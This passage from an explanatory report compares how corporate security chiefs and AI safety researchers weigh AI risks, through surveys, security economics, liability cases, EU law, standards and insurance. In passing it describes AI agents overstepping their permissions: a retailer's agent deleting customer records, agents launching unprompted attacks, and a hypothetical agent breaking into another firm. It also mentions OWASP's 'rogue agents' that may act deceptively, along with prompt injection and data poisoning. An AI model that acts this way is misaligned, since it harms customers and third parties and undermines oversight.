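O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as experts at prediction, and that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that even respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that worried people skewed the result. AI Impacts also contrasts its 15% response rate with 4%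 for the newer survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

Neither survey shows how likely extinction is. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before answering. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to one of the extinction questions ranged from 0% to 70%. In November 2026, Kauk still had to use the 2023 answers for comparison, even though AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. All these researchers answered before AI agents became as capable as they are now.

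Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that experts gave about a one in three chance that machines with human-level abilities would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. They also describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 4.75% among specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

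The estimates depend heavily on who answers. Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. People who work full-time on existential risk tend to be the most worried. A claim about what "AI experts believe" is therefore too vague for a CISO to act on.

### The two fields side by side

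The table describes typical attitudes, which many people in each field don't share. It covers security teams at organizations that deploy AI, not teams that protect frontier models.

| | Security teams at deployers | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss counts | The organisation's, including harm to its customers and staff | Everyone's, including people who never use AI |
| Time horizon | Often the next year or few | From a few years to the rest of the century |
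| Source of danger | Mostly human attackers and careless employees | Human attackers, the AI system itself, and races between developers |
| Standard of evidence | Past incidents, known flaws, logs and audits | Experiments on models, theoretical arguments and expert judgement |
| Unprecedented events | Will prepare for some, if the mechanism is well understood | Treat them as a central reason for the work |

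Much of this is inference. The first row partly reflects the wording of the security surveys, which asked about respondents' own organisations. The time horizons are also uncertain because they partly reflect the questions asked. ISACA asked about worries for the coming year, and the Delphi study asked about the next five years. The source of danger is better supported, since nearly all the threats that security leaders name involve an attacker or a mistake by staff.

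Security people sometimes take a threat seriously before they have seen it, contrary to a common claim. Leaders in PwC's survey for 2026 felt unprepared for quantum computing, although nobody has reported a break-in that used it. Mathematicians worked out decades ago how a large enough quantum computer could break widely used encryption, so a CISO can find out which systems would fail and replace them. The threat from misaligned AI is less definite. It was among the risks on which the Delphi panel disagreed most, and Saeri and colleagues attribute this to the lack of historical cases on which to base an estimate.

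### Where the fields agree

Both fields take AI-enabled cyberattacks very seriously. The Delphi panel's top concern included hacking, but it also covered biological weapons and armed drones, so some of the panellists who chose it may have had little interest in malware. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts are stronger evidence because they list cyberattacks separately. Respondents most often expected a major AI disaster to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. They also expected AI to increase ordinary crime. The median expert predicted that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid.

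A CISO and an AI safety researcher may have different attacks in mind. The CISO of a supermarket chain worries about criminals locking its ordering system, while the researcher worries about an attack that shuts down the electricity supply of several countries, or one that steals a frontier model. But many of the same defences would help against all three.

Both fields probably also see excessive permissions for AI agents as a problem, though the two groups weren't asked the same question in any of these surveys. Neither a security team nor a safety researcher would have given the retailer's agent permission to delete customer records. The security team wants narrow permissions in case someone hijacks the agent or it makes a mistake. The researcher also worries that the agent might deliberately misuse its permissions.

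At least one CISO saw much common ground in the Delphi results. Trevor Horwitz of TrustNet, a security and compliance firm, told TechTarget that many of the highest-ranked risks, including cyberattacks and the concentration of power, depend on human decisions and organisational incentives as well as technology. But a secure model can still make poor hiring decisions, and Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist whose company sells AI governance software, warned in the same article against treating security as the whole of governance.

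### Comparisons that don't work

The percentages in these surveys are not directly comparable because the questions had different formats. In the World Economic Forum's survey, where respondents picked one answer from six, 34% chose data leaks as their main concern about generative AI. In the Delphi study, where panellists picked up to three answers from 24, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given each answer about 17% in the Forum's survey and at most 12.5% in the Delphi study, so both top answers were about twice as popular as chance would predict.

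The Delphi panel's probabilities are even less comparable with the security surveys' rankings, because the panel's 21% is an estimated chance of catastrophe for the world, while the rankings concern threats to a single organisation.

The fairest comparison would ask CISOs the same open question that O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers. Only 3% of the AI researchers wrote about existential risk. If the same proportion of CISOs did, critics would probably hold it against them.

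## What are security teams rewarded and blamed for?

Critics complain that employers don't pay for work on catastrophic risk. Economists had developed most of the theory behind this complaint before anyone applied it to AI. The theory explains quite well why a bank or a retailer would spend almost nothing on preventing a global catastrophe, but it explains less well why individual security staff would not think or talk about one.

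### Who pays when security fails?

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it, such as smoke from a factory. A badly protected computer also creates one, because criminals can use it to attack someone else. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

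Some of the best evidence on how liability affects security comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, so liability seems to have affected how well banks spent their money as well as how much. Four countries are a small sample, but technology doesn't easily explain the difference, since the machines did much the same job everywhere.

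Anderson also repeats an example from the economist Hal Varian. In early 2000, attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian argued that someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer but would hardly pay $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, a company with an AI agent has an obvious reason to stop the agent from leaking the company's files, and a weaker one to stop it from attacking a stranger.

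Customers can't easily correct this by choosing safer companies. In a model from the Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), firms spend too little on protecting themselves and their clients because clients can't observe how much they spend. A regulator in the model could fix this by setting a minimum level of spending, or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on clients.

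Anderson expects problems when the people who can protect a system are not the ones who suffer if protection fails. For catastrophic AI risk, this describes frontier developers better than deployers, because developers can change how a model behaves, while most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in that.

### How much should a company spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, tried to work out how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has become a standard reference in the economics of security, and it starts with two quantities:

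- L is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks.
- v is the chance that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing more on security.

The company's expected loss is therefore v × L. If it spends an amount z on security, the chance that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The first part is the expected loss avoided, and the second is the cost of avoiding it. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. The company should spend until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

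They tried two families of formulas for S: S = v / (αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1), where α and β describe how much protection the money buys. In both families, the best level of spending is always below vL/e, where e is about 2.718. The rule that a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security comes from this result.

The best investment is often much lower. Suppose L is $400,000 and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding, so the expected loss is $200,000. With α at 0.00001 and β at 1, the first formula gives a best investment of about $41,000, or 21% of the expected loss.

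A less famous result, but one more relevant to AI, is that in the second family the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability up to a point and then falls, eventually to zero. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company trying to sell a division when so many people know about the sale that keeping it secret would cost more than it was worth. It can therefore make sense to spend nothing on a serious problem if money would do little to reduce it.

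Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% figure holds for other formulas, and later researchers found some for which the best investment can approach 100% of the expected loss. The model also counts only the company's own losses, so it leaves out externalities.

Gordon and Loeb's 37% rule isn't suitable for setting a budget for catastrophic AI risk. They assume that the loss stays below some very large number, and say that their model is not meant for national or public assets or for other cases where a loss could be catastrophic. This is because the model treats companies as risk-neutral, which means that a 1% chance of losing $100 million is no worse to them than a certain loss of $1 million. That is a reasonable assumption for stolen laptops, but not for losses that would put the company out of business. A company that disliked risk would spend more, though the model doesn't show how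 much more.

In newer work with Lei Zhou, Gordon and Loeb still recommend the 37% benchmark but list catastrophic losses among the hardest to quantify, according to *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026). They also argue that companies would spend closer to the right amount for society if they counted harm to customers, business partners and national security. This is true, but companies have little reason to count those harms.

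### A firm cannot lose more than it owns

Lawsuits can encourage companies to prevent harm to other people by making them pay for it, but Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that they work badly when the harm is larger than the wrongdoer's wealth. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability, because they lose everything either way. Shavell also gives the example of a power company with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

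In Shavell's model, a company with few enough assets takes no care at all under strict liability, where whoever causes the harm pays for it. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even some firms that couldn't pay for the full harm have a reason to be careful. Insurance is of limited help because if the person with $30,000 bought cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne.

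The interests of a firm and society can differ widely. Suppose a hypothetical firm worth €200 million faces both a data leak and an AI catastrophe that would harm all of society.

| | Data leak | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 30% | 0.1% |
| Total loss | €4 million | €10 trillion |
| Society's expected loss each year | €1.2 million | €10 billion |
| Firm's expected loss each year | €1.2 million | At most €200,000 |

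As a simplification, the firm in the table bears the whole cost of the leak. Society should then care more than 8,000 times as much about the catastrophe as about the leak, while the firm should care six times as much about the leak as about the catastrophe. This difference can arise even if everyone at the firm is sensible and well-meaning.

The firm also has very little influence over the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that spending €100,000 on better access controls would cut the annual chance of a leak from 30% to 20%. The firm would save €400,000 a year on average, so the decision is easy. If it instead spent the €100,000 on AI safety and reduced the chance of catastrophe by one part in 100,000, society would break even by avoiding €100,000 of expected loss in a year, but the firm would save only €2.

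This second problem matters more than the limit on what the firm can lose. If the annual chance of catastrophe were 1% instead of 0.1%, the firm's expected loss would be €2 million, well above its expected loss from the leak. But its €100,000 of safety spending would reduce that loss by only €20. Even a CISO who became much more worried about AI would struggle to justify the expense to the finance director.

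It is also unclear whether an ordinary firm could reduce the risk by even one part in 100,000. If the true figure is one in ten million, the money would be wasted for society as well as for the firm. A frontier developer's decisions could plausibly affect the risk far more, so the same spending might be worthwhile there.

The example leaves out that the firm's directors and staff would be among the victims. They have much more to lose than the firm's money, and some may be frightened. But the firm's spending would reduce the danger to them by the same tiny fraction, so their fear is a better reason to support regulation or change jobs than to alter the security budget.

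None of this justifies neglecting smaller disasters. If the firm's AI agent broke into another company and did €50 million of damage, the firm could afford to pay for it, and a court might order it to. Liability would then give the firm a strong reason to supervise the agent properly.

### What gets a CISO into trouble?

A company and its CISO don't always want the same thing, because the CISO also has to think about their own career and sometimes the risk of prison. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they didn't model such conflicts of interest.

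The best-known case is that of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer. In 2016, hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and 600,000 drivers. The US Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's data security at the time. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, a jury convicted Sullivan on two charges related to an attempted cover-up, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023. The charges were obstruction of justice and misprision of a felony, which means concealing a serious crime.

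Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the jury should have had to find a closer connection between his conduct and the investigation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in March 2025. The case ended in June 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, as MLex reported in *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

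The SolarWinds case ended differently. Hackers working for Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed. In October 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge threw out most of the claims in July 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot refile them.

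Both cases were about disclosure rather than simply having been hacked. Sullivan concealed a breach from the government, and the case against Brown concerned what the company had told investors. A CISO who studied both would probably take more care over public statements, keep better records and call the lawyers sooner. These are sensible lessons, but they all make the job more about proving that the company behaved properly. The cases may also explain some of the worry about personal liability in Splunk's survey. No CISO appears to have faced a comparable case for failing to consider what AI might do to society.

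CISOs often stay in a job for only a few years, though estimates vary. In the example above, a CISO who stayed for three years would have about a 66% chance of dealing with at least one leak and a 0.3% chance of seeing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe did happen, it would probably be too disruptive for anyone to review the CISO's performance afterward.

### Credit for saying yes

CISOs can also earn credit for helping the rest of the company use AI quickly, which people who complain about the focus on compliance and reputation tend to overlook. In Proofpoint's 2026 survey, 85% of CISOs said enabling the safe use of AI assistants and automation was a top priority for the next two years. But 79% said they had to manage AI risks without a proportional increase in resources or expertise, and 77% thought people expected too much of CISOs.

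Advice to CISOs encourages this. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) describes AI governance as a chance to show that security can help a business grow, and says that successful CISOs have become trusted business partners. IANS is a research and advisory firm whose clients are CISOs, so it has an interest in telling them their role should expand, though the advice may still be good for their careers.

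Reporting lines probably add to the pressure. Most CISOs report into IT leadership, and an IT chief who has promised the board an AI rollout may not welcome a subordinate who wants to slow it down. The Maryland researchers also note that finance chiefs often control the budget while CISOs and IT chiefs carry the responsibility. They suggest tying senior executives' pay to security results, as some firms have begun to do. This could increase spending on preventing leaks, but would do little about catastrophic risk unless someone found a way to measure a single company's contribution to it.

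Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, found that 48% of organisations put innovation ahead of security. The share was 61% among those that had only begun to discover which AI systems they were using. Okta sells software that controls who and what can log in to company systems, so it benefits if readers find these results alarming. Still, the results are plausible, because companies in an AI boom seem unlikely to reward their security chiefs mostly for caution.

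### Do organisations mainly protect their reputations?

In *The Risk Management of Everything*, the accounting professor Michael Power (2004) makes an argument similar to the critics' complaint. He distinguishes primary risk from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a client's accounts are seriously wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result. Power argues that auditors, insurers, governments and many others have shifted their efforts towards secondary risk, and that this is rational for each of them but dangerous for everybody else.

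Concern for reputation can also lead an organisation away from the least harmful choice. In 1995, Shell planned to sink an old oil installation, the Brent Spar, in the ocean. It estimated that this would do the least environmental damage, but campaigners organised a boycott of its petrol, which drivers in Germany and elsewhere joined. Companies learned that public anger could cost them more than the original problem. A security team that follows the same logic will worry about events that reporters can easily describe, such as a leaked customer database.

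*Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) takes the idea further, describing concern for reputation as a general influence on how organisations arrange themselves and what they notice. If so, a security team could be protecting its employer's reputation without being told to.

Applying this theory to AI raises two difficulties. First, Power concedes that the distinction between primary and secondary risk can be artificial for companies whose main asset is their brand. Second, the theory describes institutions that drift away from a job they are supposed to do for others, but a supermarket's security team never had the job of protecting humanity from AI. The theory fits frontier developers better, since they say they want to build AI safely for everyone's benefit.

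Evidence from boards only partly supports Power. Ansari and Stone report in *Why Cyber Risk Quantification Is Essential in Today's Risk Landscape* that directors and senior executives ranked cyber threats as the top near-term risk in a global survey by the consultancy Protiviti and North Carolina State University. Reputation was only one of several concerns on Proofpoint's list for boards, though all were losses to the company.

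Boards' views on AI are harder to determine. In Okta's survey, 46% of security executives said their board saw AI security as enabling business, and German and Japanese boards were the most likely to see it merely as a compliance or regulatory hurdle. Only 31% felt fully aligned with their board and senior executives about how much AI risk to accept. The US figure was 12%, but only about 43 respondents were American, so this represents roughly five people.

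These results seem to conflict with Proofpoint's, in which 85% of CISOs said their board agreed with them on cybersecurity. But the questions were different, and full alignment on AI is a higher standard than broad agreement about security. *75% CISOs Fear Executives Don’t Understand Cybersecurity Risks* (Palmer, 2026) reports a third survey, of more than 200 European CISOs, in which 78% said senior executives didn't fully understand the risks and 79% said leaders' support for security awareness work faded over time. MetaCompliance, which ran that survey, sells security awareness training.

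Annual reports are a better test of Power's theory because companies write them themselves. The Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Reputational risk was the most common, at 38%, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%, as Power would expect.

But American companies list risks in their annual reports to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, and partly to make it harder for investors to sue them later. A company has no reason to mention that AI might kill a million people unless this would also hurt its business. Lawyers also draft much of the text, so the reports are a poor guide to what a CISO worries about.

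Concern for reputation could conceivably make companies take loss of control more seriously. If an AI agent caused a frightening accident, the company that deployed it might face far more public anger than the damage would justify. But Information Age's report on the unprompted attacks by AI agents named the agents' developers. If developers usually take the blame, deployers will have less reason to worry about their reputations.

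### Who controls the money for AI security?

A CISO needs authority and a budget to do anything unusual. IANS and the recruiters Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs about this in April and May 2026. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) compares those who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic.

| | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
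|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% |
| CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

At least half of each group controlled the AI security budget, so a lack of control over money can't fully explain their priorities. But that budget is for protecting the company's AI systems and data, and a CISO who spent it studying misaligned AI might have to explain why.

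The survey doesn't show how many CISOs are in charge of AI governance, because responsibility can be clear and still belong to the legal department. In Splunk's survey, 96% of CISOs said they oversaw AI governance and risk, which is hard to reconcile with IAPP's finding that security had primary responsibility in only 5% of organisations. The IAPP survey is two years older, though, and several departments can oversee AI governance even if only one leads it. CISOs may also overstate their own role.

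With only 113 respondents, the exact gaps between optimists and pessimists are unreliable. The cause is also unclear. Good budgets may make CISOs optimistic, or well-run companies may have both good budgets and optimistic CISOs. Lagonsin also reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, against 7.8 for those with immature ones. Nothing suggests that either group was thinking about risks to society. A well-run security programme can make a company much safer without changing the chance of a global catastrophe, so a CISO who rated that chance honestly would give about the same score at either kind of company.

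### What about professional duty?

Many security professionals would object to this account of their motives. ISC2, a professional association that awards one of the field's best-known certificates, puts protecting society and the common good ahead of service to employers and clients in its code of ethics, and members are supposed to follow that order when their duties conflict. Security researchers regularly report flaws in products they don't own, sometimes without pay, and volunteers maintain free tools. Varian's reasoning about the $1 would predict much less of this work.

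Incentives probably explain how companies spend their money better than they explain what security staff care about. A CISO may sincerely want to protect society, but the budget belongs to the company, and a code of ethics doesn't specify what a supermarket should do about misaligned AI. A sense of duty is likely to matter most when acting on it takes few resources.

After the retailer's AI agent deleted customer records, for example, a security analyst could describe the incident to the model's developer in an hour, which might help every other company that uses the model. A conscientious analyst might want to do this even though the retailer would gain very little. But the retailer's lawyers might prefer not to put in writing that its agent destroyed customer data.

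## How do laws, standards and insurers decide which AI threats get attention?

Security teams find it easier to get money for work that the law requires. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveyed 1,080 professionals, and 70% named regulatory compliance as a main driver of their organisation's security spending (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025, *NIS Investments 2025*).

The laws that bind organizations that deploy AI mostly concern personal data, interrupted services, investors' money and individual rights. Some guidance that security teams read mentions catastrophic harm and rogue AI agents, but a bank or a retailer can usually ignore it without breaking any law.

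### How strong is the evidence for compliance?

The survey report calls compliance "the main driver" of investment, which slightly overstates the result. According to the companion document by Philippou and colleagues, respondents could choose up to three drivers, so the 70% who chose compliance include people for whom it came second or third. The next most common answer was reducing risk and preventing damage, "reputational or financial" (42%), followed by security requirements in the supply chain (29%). Only 7% chose requests from executives or the board, and 5% chose insurers' conditions.

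This supports the critics better than the surveys of security leaders' worries do, but the 42% doesn't measure concern for reputation alone. A CISO who bought better backups to survive a ransomware attack could have picked the same answer. Respondents' reasons for spending money also differ from their worries. When ENISA asked the same people which threats concerned them most, 55% chose ransomware and 47% chose attacks through suppliers.

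The 70% may also be higher than it would be elsewhere. Everyone in the survey worked in a sector covered by NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, and the question was about 2024, when member states were supposed to write NIS2 into national law. Most respondents were senior, and senior people seem to notice regulation more. The trade news site CIO Influence describes a survey of 371 IT and security decision-makers by the security company Open Systems. In it, 43% of all organisations said EU rules directly shaped their security investments and choice of suppliers, compared with nearly three quarters of top executives.

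ENISA also asked respondents what their security investments had achieved in the past year, and 45% named better compliance, 41% better identification and reduction of risks, 35% faster detection of incidents and 26% better response. Only 4% reported no measurable improvement. Philippou and colleagues present these as benefits of spending driven by compliance, but the question covered all security spending, not just spending driven by compliance, and respondents were assessing their own work. ENISA also helps to put EU security law into practice, so it has some interest in finding that the law works.

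Banks were an exception, as compliance was about level with their other reasons for spending. Philippou and colleagues suggest, plausibly given decades of inspections by supervisors, that banks have absorbed the rules into their daily work. Banks also lose money directly to fraud, so they may need less encouragement to spend. If the first explanation is right, compliance may become less dominant in other industries as they get used to NIS2. Only about a quarter of all respondents named better compliance as a main aim for the coming year.

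### From a legal duty to a team's task

Suppose the retailer from earlier sections also uses an AI system to sort job applications. The EU's AI Act classes this as a high-risk use. From December 2027, organisations that deploy such a system will have to keep the logs it generates for at least six months, where they control those logs. The duty might reach the security team like this:

1. The retailer's lawyers conclude that the system is high-risk and that the duty applies.
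2. The compliance staff add a line to the company's list of controls, the safeguards it has committed to maintain. The line reads "keep logs from high-risk AI systems for six months", and someone in the security team becomes its owner.
3. An auditor asks for proof. The owner supplies a screenshot of the storage settings and a log from five months ago.
4. The owner asks for money for storage and staff time in the next budget, and gives the law as the reason.
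5. The CISO starts reporting the share of high-risk AI systems that meet the rule to the board every quarter.

Logs are kept so that someone can find out what the system did and why. An AI safety researcher would want them too, mainly so that someone would read them. But by the fifth step, the CISO can report 100% compliance even if nobody has ever opened a log. The Act also requires deployers to monitor how a high-risk system behaves, but monitoring is harder to prove with a screenshot than storage is, so it may get less attention.

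The fourth step matters most for the competition between threats. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for some kinds of high-risk system. A deployer that breaks its duties for these systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A finance director can compare the cost of compliance with the fine. In the earlier example of the €200 million firm, by contrast, spending €100,000 on preventing an AI catastrophe saved the firm €2.

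Vendors encourage CISOs to argue this way. HaystackID's *ENISA 2025 NIS Investments Report*, a newsletter article from a company that sells data and legal services, advises boards that security spending is now "a cost of market access" rather than discretionary. A CISO can't justify research on misaligned AI as a cost of market access.

Laws seem to have increased security spending in Europe. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, the previous edition of the survey, found that median spending on security had doubled in a year, from €0.7 million to €1.4 million. Most organisations expected a further one-off or permanent increase to comply with NIS2, and 89% expected to need more security staff, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. But staff were harder to find than money. In the 2025 survey, security employees made up 10.6% of IT employees, the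 lowest share ENISA had recorded, while more of the money was going to technology and outside services. Buying a tool that stores logs doesn't give a company the staff time it needs to think about threats that aren't on the list.

EU lawmakers classified most AI systems by their purpose, such as hiring, lending or marking exams, and gave little weight to their permissions. The retailer's other agent, the one that deleted customer records, was merging duplicate entries, which is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty to keep logs would therefore not apply to it, although it could do more damage than the system that sorts applications.

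### What the law requires of deployers

Four other sets of rules affect many security teams. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law. NIS2 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms. In the United States, rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 require publicly traded companies to disclose serious security incidents.

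| Rules | Main duties for a deployer | When to report an incident | Whose harm matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Protect personal data in proportion to the risk, and assess especially risky uses beforehand | Within 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely | People whose data it is |
| NIS2 | Manage security risks, including continuity, suppliers and software flaws | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Users of the service, and others who depend on it |
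| DORA | Manage and test technology risks, and keep a register of technology suppliers | Within 4 hours of classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of discovering it | Customers and the financial system |
| US securities rules | Describe security risk management in annual reports | Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material | Investors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Follow the supplier's instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep logs | Tell the supplier about a serious incident immediately | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |

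The first four already apply. The high-risk duties in the AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed most of them to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline updated in October 2026, the law should take full effect in 2028. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were relieved. An overloaded security team will probably turn to duties with earlier deadlines.

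Lawyers disagree about whether the delay achieved much else. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act is too demanding and the changes are more cosmetic than real. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the academic project ALFIE, notes that the amendment also simplified duties for smaller organisations and extended restrictions on harmful uses, such as making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Lawmakers can therefore extend the law to a new AI harm fairly quickly when it is visible and has identifiable victims.

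The delay did not cover every duty. Clancy reports that from August 2026 banks had to tell customers when they were using a chatbot. Strictly, the Act places this duty on the chatbot's provider, but a bank can become the provider of a system it commissions and puts into service under its own name. Mills points out that a company that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use also takes on the provider's heavier duties. If the retailer's recruiters started sorting applications with a general-purpose chatbot, the retailer might become a provider without noticing. Security teams therefore have a legal reason to look for shadow AI, in addition to their worries about leaks.

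None of these laws requires an ordinary deployer to consider human extinction or loss of control. The AI Act addresses the most extreme risks from general-purpose models, but mainly through duties on the companies that develop them.

NIS2 comes closest to covering harm to society. Under it, organisations must take account of the severity of possible incidents, including their "societal and economic impact", when choosing safeguards. Incidents without an attacker also count, so if an electricity company's AI agent could black out a region by mistake, the company already has a legal reason to prepare for it.

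An organisation may not have to report harm that its AI agent does to others. Suppose the electricity company's agent broke into another company without affecting the electricity company's own data or services. NIS2 requires an organisation to report incidents that significantly affect the services it provides, so the electricity company would probably have nothing to report under that law, though the victim might. This is an example of the externality described in the previous section, because the duty to report falls on the organisation whose services are affected rather than the one whose agent caused the damage.

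### Do standards mention rogue AI?

Security teams also use standards and published lists of threats, which are more detailed than the law. The table covers five that deal specifically with AI.

| Document | Catastrophic harm or rogue agents | Binding or audited |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Mentions catastrophic risks briefly | Voluntary, with no official certificate |
| NIST's draft cybersecurity profile for AI | Neither is one of its main subjects | Voluntary, with no official certificate |
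| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires an assessment of effects on society, without naming catastrophe | Voluntary, but auditors can certify it |
| OWASP's list for language models | Covers AI systems with too much power to act | Voluntary and not certified |
| OWASP's list for agents | Names rogue agents | Voluntary and not certified |

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers harm to people, organisations and wider systems such as the global financial system, and advises organisations to safely stop developing or deploying an AI system if catastrophic risks are present. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one of twelve risks. A security team that used the framework could therefore bring up catastrophic risk while following mainstream guidance. But the framework gives deployers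 little help in working out whether such a risk is present.

CISOs are more likely to use the cybersecurity profile, because it builds on a NIST framework that many of them already follow. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025. Its three parts cover protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI, which matches how security professionals usually talk about "AI security". No part is specifically about AI systems that do harm without an attacker, although safeguards such as limited permissions would help there too.

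ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI. It is the only one of the five that leads to a certificate from an outside auditor. The organisation has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, but in practice the auditor mainly checks that the organisation has a sensible process and follows it. The retailer could conclude, almost certainly correctly, that its system for sorting job applications poses no catastrophic risk.

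OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, comes closest to AI safety researchers' concerns. The 2025 edition of its list of risks for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", meaning an AI system has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. This closely describes the retailer's database agent, and it applies whether the cause is an attacker or a mistake by the model. Other entries include prompt injection, leaks of sensitive information and data poisoning.

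OWASP published a separate list for AI agents in December 2025. Most of its ten entries involve attackers who redirect an agent, corrupt its memory or abuse its credentials. The tenth is "rogue agents", which depart from their intended purpose and may act deceptively. Ordinary security guidance therefore now includes the idea of an AI system that works against its users. The recommended defences are familiar to security teams, such as watching for unusual behaviour and being able to cut an agent off. But the list mostly covers harm to the organisation and its users, and it does not address whether humanity could lose control of AI.

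Contracts can make voluntary standards compulsory. Philippou and colleagues found that 63% of organisations require suppliers to follow security standards and hold certificates, 54% assess or audit suppliers' risks, and 48% write security requirements into contracts. A software company that wants hospitals as customers may therefore have to get a certificate. This favours standards that lead to a certificate, such as ISO's, over guidance such as OWASP's list, which gives suppliers no comparable proof to attach to a bid.

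### What insurers ask and what they exclude

Insurers influence security teams through the questions they ask before selling cyber insurance. They typically ask whether staff need more than a password to log in, whether the company keeps backups that an intruder can't reach, and how quickly it fixes known flaws. Some insurers have added questions about AI, such as whether the company has rules for using it and whether staff confirm large payments through a second channel in case a caller's voice is fake.

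These questions have a sounder basis than many standards because insurers can compare the answers with later claims. Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, did this in 2023 and found that hardening, which includes switching off unneeded features and tightening default settings, was most strongly associated with fewer incidents. Well-run companies probably do more hardening and have fewer incidents for other reasons, so the effect may be smaller than it looks. Claims also cover only insured harm that has already happened, so insurers can use them to learn a lot about ransomware but nothing about loss of control over AI.

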